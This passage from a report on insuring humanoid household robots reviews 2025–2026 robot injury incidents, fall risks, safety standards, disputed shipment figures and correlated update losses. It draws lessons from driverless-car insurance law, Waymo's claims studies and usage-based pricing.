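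The parties had settled by the end of August 2026, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), though the amount does not seem to be public. The entry comes from an international AI incident monitor that uses AI to write its summaries. It is dated nine months after the accident and attributes the injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", whereas the museum blamed the operator. An insurer that simply counted entries could record the injury under the wrong year and cause.

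Several other spectators were hurt in 2026:

- In February, a robot collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026). Futurism describes a Unitree G1 that lost its balance at a show early in the year, fell, thrashed its limbs and hit a man in the nose. These may be the same accident.
- In March, a dancing robot in a Shaanxi shopping mall hit a child in the face with its arm. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) says it failed to detect the child and carried on dancing.
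- In June, a robot doing martial arts kicked a boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Xinjiang. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies it as probably a G1 and mentions a lack of clear barriers. The boy was not seriously hurt, according to the Shanghai Daily report cited in The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026).

Engineers have also had accidents with humanoid robots. In one test, a Unitree G1 kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements (OECD, *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, 2025). In another, a larger Unitree H1 hanging from a crane thrashed, brought the crane down and narrowly missed the technicians (OECD, *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*, 2025).

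Damage to the robots themselves seems common. During preparations for two Beijing events in August 2026, robots ran into barriers and at least one broke at the waist, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026). Repairs may cost less than the invented figure of $5,000, since the first documented Chinese claim, for a fall that broke a camera, came to under $1,000.

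Lawsuits add little to the record so far. A former engineer at the American maker Figure AI alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that the company fired him for warning about it, according to OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), but the case does not concern an injury. In another case, a technician is seeking $51 million from Tesla and the robot maker FANUC, but the machine was a production-line arm rather than a humanoid, according to Today's General Counsel's *Tesla Assembly-Line Robot Lawsuit Raises Major Safety Questions* (2025). The case still shows how large a claim can get in an American court, since an award of that size would equal the cost of 510 average injuries in the example.

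The reports of these accidents mention no recalls, so it is unclear whether any maker changed its robots as a result.

This record is a poor guide to household risk because the injured spectators were at shows, where robots kick and dance close to crowds. Operators often control such robots remotely, as robotics researchers noted in AlterNet after a 2025 near miss at a festival. A household insurer can probably ignore the spinning kicks, but it should worry more about the robot that lost its balance and the one that didn't detect a child, because both accidents could easily happen in a kitchen.

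### Falls, stop buttons and safety standards

A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so its knees can fold when someone cuts the power. Brakes could lock the joints, but the robot would then be standing rigid on two small feet, and it would topple if it was in the middle of a step.

A robot with NEO's published height and weight, 1.68 metres and 30 kg, would release up to about 250 joules in a full fall, assuming its centre of mass is halfway up. That is about the same as a 5 kg weight dropped from five metres. NEO's soft body should absorb some of that energy, and the floor would too. A 100 kg robot of the same height would release more than three times as much.

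Leaving a robot's power on can be worse than cutting it. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes an H1's violent movements in a laboratory accident to badly tuned software that was trying to rebalance it, and says the engineers regained control only by shutting off all the power. Ideally, a stop button would make a robot sit down before switching it off, but sitting down requires working motors and software, and those may be what has failed.

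Insurers often rely on safety standards when they have few claims to study. The most relevant published standard for a household robot is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its 2014 edition sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that fetch and carry things. By 2025, ISO was working on a revision to cover service robots more broadly.

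A newer project, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that must balance actively, on legs or wheels. It was still a draft in 2025, and probably in August 2026 too, when Madhok referred to draft guidance on toppling robots. Neither standard was written for a walking robot in a kitchen, since ISO 13482 predates such machines and ISO 25785-1 is for workplaces. An insurer could still require ISO 13482 as a minimum, but couldn't use a certificate to estimate how many injuries to expect per thousand robots.

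The fall risk of an average humanoid may also change quickly. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects wheeled humanoids to be among the fastest-growing types because they are stable and suit indoor work. If that forecast is right, claims from today's two-legged performers will become less useful for pricing the robots that insurers cover.

### Why the shipment figures disagree

To calculate an accident rate, an insurer also needs to know how many robots there are. The table compares four counts for the first half of 2026, from TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), Counterpoint Research (2026), ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

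| Who counted | Robots counted | AgiBot | Unitree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, a US research firm | About 19,100 worldwide | 8,400 | 5,900 | TechRepublic |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide | 9,700 | More than 7,000 | Counterpoint Research |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese body | More than 30,000 from Chinese makers | Not given | Not given | ChinaTechNews |
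| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, an industry body | More than 40,000 from China | Not given | Not given | Tao and Zhang |

*China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the Committee of 100 did not disclose how it counted shipments. A month earlier, a Chinese vice-minister of industry had given the same figure of more than 40,000 for robots produced, according to C114通信网's *工信部：我国人形机器人今年产量或将超过10万台* (2026). The committee may have been counting production too.

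The highest count of humanoids for the first half of 2026 is more than double the lowest. If Unitree is typical, only part of that gap could come from some counts covering robots built and others covering robots shipped or sold. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, so production exceeded sales by only about 10%.

Most of the difference probably comes from smaller makers, or from machines that the research firms don't count as humanoids. By Counterpoint's count, AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 16,700 robots. If the committee's figure for those two is similar, it must have counted more than 23,000 robots from other Chinese makers, while Counterpoint found only about 5,000 from all other makers worldwide. Small, cheap robots may explain the gap, as some new models cost less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*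 (2026).

The committee may also have counted orders, though there is no evidence that it did. UBTech announced 13,361 orders for its U1 robot by 30 June, according to *上半年中国人形机器人出货量已超过4万台，广东贡献量如何？* (杭, 2026), but Counterpoint puts its deliveries for the half-year at only around a thousand.

The lower counts are more useful to an insurer because they name the makers, so it can compare them with company accounts. Even these counts differ by more than 15% for AgiBot and Unitree. Estimates for 2025 also range from more than 13,000 robots in a count cited by Fortune (2026) to about 18,000 in one cited by China Daily's *China's humanoid robots take the lead* (2026).

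### Why hours matter more than shipments

A robot can hurt someone only while it is switched on and near people, and shipment figures don't show how often that happens. Some of the robots Unitree shipped in 2025 were still awaiting customer acceptance at year-end. Other robots are used heavily. SUPCON, a technology firm, told Reuters that its 15 traffic robots in Hangzhou had issued more than 170,000 warnings since May, or over 11,000 each, though Garlick notes that Reuters could not verify this.

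If humanoids injured someone once in every million working hours, a thousand factory robots that each worked 2,000 hours a year would cause two injuries a year. A thousand rental robots that each worked 100 hours a year would cause one every ten years. An insurer that charged the same premium per robot for both fleets would charge far too little for the factory robots or far too much for the rental robots.

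It is unclear what most humanoids do. Smart Analytics Global says more than 70% of the first-half shipments went to industrial or commercial uses. Counterpoint says more than 60% went to entertainment, research and producing training data, with 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehouses. Both could be right if "commercial" includes some entertainment, such as a robot dancing at a shop opening. Some factory robots are also there largely to learn. Insurance Journal's *China Sends Robots Into the World to Learn How to Be Human* (2026) describes Chinese start-ups sending out humanoids to collect data for better AI models.

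The accidents described above still allow a very rough estimate of the injury rate. They injured about five people between November 2025 and June 2026. If an average of 20,000 to 40,000 humanoids existed over those eight months, that is 13,000 to 27,000 robot-years, which gives a rate of about 0.02% to 0.04% per robot per year. But people are more likely to film and share a kick to the face than a bruised shin in a warehouse. If the press missed four injuries out of five, the rate would be about 0.1% to 0.2%. An insurer therefore can't tell from the public record whether $462 is too much or too little.

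Telemetry would help because an insurer could then charge by the hour, much as robotaxi cover can be priced by the mile. China Daily reports that Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, already charges $30 an hour to clean homes with Unitree humanoids, so its bills would give an insurer a good record of how long the robots had spent in people's houses.

Such data will take time to build up. Smart Analytics Global does not expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a meaningful mass market within five years.

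### When one update causes many claims

The formula so far treats accidents as independent, but one bad update can affect every robot of a model at once. The market's concentration increases this risk. According to Smart Analytics Global, AgiBot has 44% of shipments and Unitree 31%, and Chinese makers together have more than 97%.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 robots, split among makers in the same proportions as the world market, so 440 come from AgiBot. Suppose also that each maker has a 1% chance per year of releasing an update that makes a tenth of its robots fall and break, and that each broken robot costs the insurer $5,000. This adds only $5 a year to the expected loss per robot. But if AgiBot releases the bad update, the insurer gets 44 claims at once, totaling $220,000, compared with the $300,000 it had set aside for the whole year's ordinary claims.

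Correlated losses are expensive mainly because the insurer has to keep money in reserve for such a year. If holding an extra $220,000 costs it 8% a year, it pays $17,600, or $17.60 per robot, more than three times the expected loss of $5. If all 1,000 robots came from one maker, the possible loss would be $500,000 and holding the money would cost $40 per robot, although the expected loss would still be $5.

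Market share is only a rough measure of this danger. AgiBot has three product lines, and an update for one may not affect the others. Tau Robotics uses Unitree robots but designs its own cameras, claws and onboard computer. A weak Unitree knee joint could therefore affect Tau's robots, but a mistake in Tau's software would not affect other Unitree owners. The market also differs by country. In July 2026, US regulators restricted new foreign-made humanoids, so American insurers may cover fewer Chinese robots but also have fewer makers across which to spread the risk.

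Robots that learn from their surroundings may change how they make decisions after purchase, according to CLM, a magazine for the claims industry. Two robots from the same batch might then behave differently, which would make them less likely to fail at the same time, but the insurer would also know less about each robot it had agreed to cover.

### What insurers can do, and what it costs the buyer

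A liability limit is probably the most effective tool against rare, very large claims. In the example with nine $10,000 injuries and one $910,000 injury, a $250,000 limit cuts the insurer's average injury payment from $100,000 to $34,000. With that limit, the premium at the pessimistic rate of 0.3% is about $465, almost the same as the original $462. But the owner responsible for the severe injury would owe the remaining $660,000 herself, and the injured person might never get it.

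Exclusions also lower the price. If software faults caused half of all damage, excluding them would reduce the expected loss by $100 and the premium by about $154. That could be a good deal for an owner who can afford a new robot, but it would be a bad one for a family that bought the policy out of worry about software.

The insurer can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer might agree to pay whatever a single bad update costs above $100,000. If this cost $20 per robot and the insurer treated it like an expected claim, the buyer would pay about $31 more. In return, the insurer would be better able to pay every claim after a bad update. But the reinsurer has no better accident data, and it may reinsure several insurers that cover the same robots. Tokio Marine's two insurers could face a similar problem within their own group if both covered the same model. Neither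 appears to have said how it reinsures its robot policies.

An insurer could also cover only approved models, such as those that meet ISO 13482, sit down before they switch off and keep good logs. Buyers would have fewer robots to choose from, and someone who already owns an unapproved one may get no cover at all. A short list could also expose the insurer to many claims at once. If only two models were approved, each robot might be safer, but a single bad update could reach half of the insured robots.

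Finally, the insurer can add a surcharge for its own uncertainty. Raising the premium from $462 to $769 would take a surcharge of 67%. A 20% surcharge, the figure reported for the Japanese policy, would raise the $462 premium to $554, enough to cover an injury rate of 0.16%. A surcharge doesn't reduce the cover, so it is better than a low limit for an owner who could not afford a large claim. But careful owners pay it too, and if too many of them decide not to buy, the insurer is left with the riskier robots and has to raise the price again. Short policies, like those sold by the day in China, reduce this problem because the insurer can correct a bad price sooner, but the buyer can't be sure what next month's cover will cost.

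## Driverless cars, an earlier machine insured before there was data

On 7 June 2016, Adrian Flux launched what it called the UK's first driverless car policy, although Britain had no fully driverless cars on its roads. The broker described the policy as "ready to use should the laws change" (Kubiak, 2016, *UK's first driverless car insurance policy launches*). Engadget's *The UK gets its first driverless car insurer* (2016) called it basically a standard car policy with additions.

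Adrian Flux's *Driverless Car Insurance* lists the policy's additions, which include cover for hacking, satellite outages and software faults. The additions also cover owners who don't install an update within 24 hours of the manufacturer's notice, or who don't use the manual override to avoid an accident when the software or machinery fails.

Commentators disagreed about those last two. Insurance Post's *Driverless car insurance policy launched by broker Adrian Flux* reported that the policy covers accidents even when the driver could have taken back control. Shelley (2016), in *Insurance for self-driving cars*, wrote that it does not cover late updates or a driver's failure to take over when the car gives up control. The broker's own page is the better source on updates, and it lists late updates as covered. Both accounts of control could be right, because a car can hand control to its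 driver without having failed.

Tellus Venture read the policy document soon after the launch and found that it defined "car" but not "driverless". Leaving the term undefined made the policy usable from the start, since it also covered features already on sale. WiredGov's *Driverless Car Insurance Becomes a Reality* (2016) mentions assisted braking and automated parking among these features.

Adrian Flux does not appear to have published any sales or claims figures for the policy. Few private customers, if any, can have used its cover for fully driverless cars, because no car on sale in Britain seems to have government authorisation to drive itself yet. Claims involving assisted braking would look much like other motor claims. After ten years, the policy has therefore produced no public data that would help an insurer price cover for a robot.

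### The insurer pays first

The law changed more than the insurance policy did. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident in Britain while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured. Those people don't have to prove that anybody was careless or that the car was defective.

Suppose a car swerves onto the pavement after a faulty update and injures a pedestrian, whose claim is worth £15,000. The car's insurer pays her, then tries to recover the money from anyone else who was liable to her, such as the manufacturer. If the manufacturer has a defence under product liability law because the fault arose after it supplied the car, the insurer may recover nothing. The Act makes fault no easier to prove, but it moves that job from the pedestrian to a company with lawyers and engineers, and she is paid in the meantime.

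The Act also covers the person in the driving seat, whereas household liability cover usually excludes the policyholder and her family. The insurer owes that person nothing if the accident was entirely due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when it wasn't appropriate. It can also refuse to pay for an insured person's own injuries if they result from software changes the policy prohibits, or from a failure to install an update she should have known was critical to safety. It still has to pay an injured pedestrian, though it may then reclaim the money from the insured person. The 2016 policy was more generous about late updates than the Act requires.

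These rules have been in force since April 2021, but they applied only to vehicles on a government list, which was still empty when Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. That Act replaces the list with a system of authorisation. It requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and makes a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how each authorised car drives. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for most offences arising from how the car drives itself. If nobody in the car is in charge of it, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties.

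The government is bringing the 2024 Act into force in stages. In June 2025 it said it would bring forward permits for driverless taxi and bus services so that pilots could start in spring 2026, and that the full Act would follow in the second half of 2027. The authorisation of private cars, and the immunity that depends on it, are therefore probably not available yet. Wilson (2026), in *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi*, reported in September that Wayve and Uber had launched a taxi service in London, but it is supervised. Under the full system, injured people will still claim from the motor insurer first, according to Insurance Business' *Google joins line up of London robotaxi launches*.

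### How driving data got into the price

Insurers had the legal framework for driverless cars before they had data on them. In 2022, Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as a Google project, and Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, agreed to develop new ways to measure the risk. Waymo (2022) explained that ordinary actuarial methods rely on past collisions, and there had been too few.

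Their first study compared claims against Waymo with claims against private cars from the same ZIP codes in San Francisco and Phoenix. It counted claims that had led, or would probably lead, to a liability payment. Over 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 property damage claims per million miles for human drivers.

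The second study covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) reports nine property damage claims and two injury claims, which were 88% and 92% below the human rates. At those human rates, people would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Waymo (2024) reports reductions of 86% and 90% compared with people driving the latest models, so the age of the cars could explain only some of the gap.

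Two injuries is a small number to base a price on. At the usual 95% confidence level, Waymo's true rate could be as high as about seven injuries over that distance, which is still less than a third of 25. The study can reach a firm conclusion from two claims only because insurers know so much about human drivers.

It has other weaknesses. Waymo supplied its own claims data, helped write the study, and chose the cities, none of which has much snow. The human comparison is also open to question. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that the first study relied on estimates of how far insured people drove in a year, which may be inaccurate. But people would have to drive more than four times as far as estimated to close the gap in property damage claims, so this objection mostly concerns the size of the difference rather than whether it exists.

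Waymo's cars also had fewer injury claims with trained people at the wheel. Over 14.4 million miles, they had 0.55 claims per million miles, against 1.01 for ordinary drivers. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, part of Waymo's advantage comes from running a professional fleet of well-maintained cars, and an insurer shouldn't expect as large an advantage from software in a private car.

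Waymo has driven much further since, passing 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. Jang finds that an insurer still can't set a price directly from this record. Jang analysed 648 crashes over about 116 million miles, using a federal database that also includes crashes that wouldn't lead to a claim against Waymo. The best estimate for each city gave only 12% to 46% of the weight to that city's own record and the rest to the wider pool.

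This is partly because more than 90% of the miles were in three cities, which may be poor guides to Boston or Miami. Jang tried to improve the estimates by giving a model information on which cities have similar roads and traffic, but calculated that Waymo would need to operate in about twelve cities before the benefit became detectable. Each software release also changes the risk. Jang treats the mid-2023 and mid-2024 Waymo systems as different drivers, so each version has far fewer miles than the total.

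### Half price when the car drives

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would halve its per-mile price for Teslas while their Full Self-Driving software is engaged. Lemonade said that the software has fewer accidents and that data from the car's computer lets it set prices more precisely (彭, 2026, *美国保险公司推出“自动驾驶车辆险”，特斯拉FSD用户保费减半*). It had extended the cover to Colorado by June (Recamara, 2026, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*) and added Teslas with older computers in October (Lemonade, 2026).

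Suppose the normal price is 8 cents a mile and a driver covers 1,000 miles a month, 600 of them with the software on. She pays $32 for the 400 miles she drives herself and $24 for the other 600. Her bill falls by 30%, from $80 to $56.

Lemonade's half price per mile may not mean that the software halves the risk. People may switch it on mostly on easy roads, where they would have had fewer accidents anyway. Tesla has also sold it as a system that a human must supervise, so Lemonade is pricing a car and an attentive driver together. Waymo's results can't be used to determine how much Tesla's software reduces risk, because Waymo uses different software and has nobody at the wheel.

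Other insurers are more cautious. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, considers Waymo's crash data promising but narrow (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). NAMIC, an association of American mutual insurers, wants credible data on how often claims happen, what causes them and what they cost before its members price automated miles differently. That standard is sensible for a whole industry, but some insurer has to sell the first policies to produce the claims data. Lemonade can see which miles the software drove, which makes it easier to notice a bad price and correct it.

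Robotaxis need a different kind of cover because the customer runs a fleet. On 16 September 2026, Waymo and Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, announced that they would jointly develop fleet, general liability and product liability insurance. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) adds that the deal includes claims handling, vehicle recovery and possibly joint research once there is operating data. Waymo plans to launch in Munich at the end of 2027.

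PYMNTS reported that the cover was for London and Munich. But the summary in Allianz Partners' *Press Releases* says only that the work will begin in Germany and may extend to other markets, so the London cover is doubtful. Waymo was still testing in London in September.

In the United States, 38 states have rules on liability cover for automated vehicles. PYMNTS reports minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. A high minimum keeps out small operators that can't find an insurer, but it also protects victims of a rare, severe accident. The law firm Weightmans notes that US regulators investigated a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

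### Compulsory cover

Household robots have no equivalent of compulsory motor insurance. In Britain, anyone who uses a car on a public road must be insured against injuring other people. The 2018 Act depends on this requirement because it has the insurer pay first. Even home insurance is voluntary, so a visitor injured by a robot may find that its owner has no insurance.

Workplaces are a little better covered. Most British employers must insure against injuries to their staff, but not to customers or visitors, and an injured employee still has to show that the employer was legally liable. If a shop's robot knocks over a cleaner on its staff and a shopper, the cleaner could therefore have an insurer to claim from while the shopper has none.

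Parliament could make insurance compulsory for humanoid robots. There is a precedent for this in the home, since owners of XL Bully dogs in England and Wales must have third-party insurance to keep them legally. Enforcement would be harder than for cars, which the police can stop on the road. With so few robots in British homes, it might be simpler to make the manufacturer or importer pay injured people first and then reclaim the money from the owner if the owner was careless. There are far fewer manufacturers than households, and manufacturers have the robots' data. Robots bought directly from foreign manufacturers would still be a problem.

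Allianz's *The future of safe and sustainable mobility* argues that liability should stay with the car's owner and that the insurer should compensate victims quickly. Insurers prefer that every owner buy a policy, but quick compensation is a good argument for owner liability.

### A registration number

Robots have serial numbers, but no public register links a robot to its owner and insurer. Number plates make that link for cars, which matters most after a hit-and-run. A register would be less useful for robots in homes, where an injured guest knows whose robot it was, than for delivery or security robots, which can injure a stranger in the street and leave.

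For insurers, the main benefit of a register would be an accurate count of the robots of each model in use, which they can't get from shipment figures that differ by a factor of two. They could also check whether a second-hand robot had already fallen down the stairs. A register is probably the easiest of the missing pieces to create, because Britain already requires most drone operators to register, and manufacturers could enter each robot when its owner first connects it.

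### A robot's equivalent of the mile

Every car has an odometer, and insurers have long known roughly how many claims to expect per million miles. The closest equivalent for a robot is an hour of work near people, but manufacturers have no common definition of one, so a robot that stands in the hall for eight hours and one that cooks for eight hours could both record a full day.

Miles aren't all alike either, as Jang's trouble with new cities shows, but insurers have still been able to use them to set prices. A robot insurer could start by counting the hours a robot is switched on, the hours it is moving, and the hours it is moving with a person within reach. The robot's sensors should be able to record all three. The obstacle is that the data usually goes to the manufacturer. An insurer could make sharing it a condition of cover, much as Lemonade's discount depends on data from the car.

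Allianz wants unrestricted access to vehicle data relevant to accidents and safety. *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?* (Allchorne, 2026), a blog post sponsored by a law firm, advises insurers to keep to core data sets if possible. That advice is even better for robots, because their cameras can be in people's bedrooms. An insurer needs to know whether the robot was moving and whether someone was close to it, but it rarely needs the video.

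Insurers will also need longer to gather useful claims data on robots. The second Waymo study covered 25.3 million miles, or about 2,100 years of driving at 12,000 miles a year. Human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims over that distance. At the invented rate of 0.1% a year used earlier, 2,100 years of robot use would produce only about two claims.

### A human record to compare with

The long record of human driving accidents is the hardest thing to reproduce for humanoid robots. In 2016, an insurer with no driverless claims could start from the price of insuring an ordinary car and adjust it. No one has a similar figure for housework. Hospitals count some of the people who burn themselves at the stove, but not the hours people spend cooking. Someone who drops a pan on her own foot doesn't make a liability claim, so liability insurers have no record of the accident.

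Workplace records are better, because employers generally know how many hours their staff worked and have to report serious injuries. A hospital group could therefore compare how often robots and porters injure someone per thousand hours of moving linen. The wards and shifts would have to be similar, or the comparison would be skewed, as Tesla's was by easier roads.

A household comparison would need a survey or trial in which families recorded chores and accidents with and without a robot. A small study could count broken plates, but serious injuries would be too rare to measure unless thousands of families took part.
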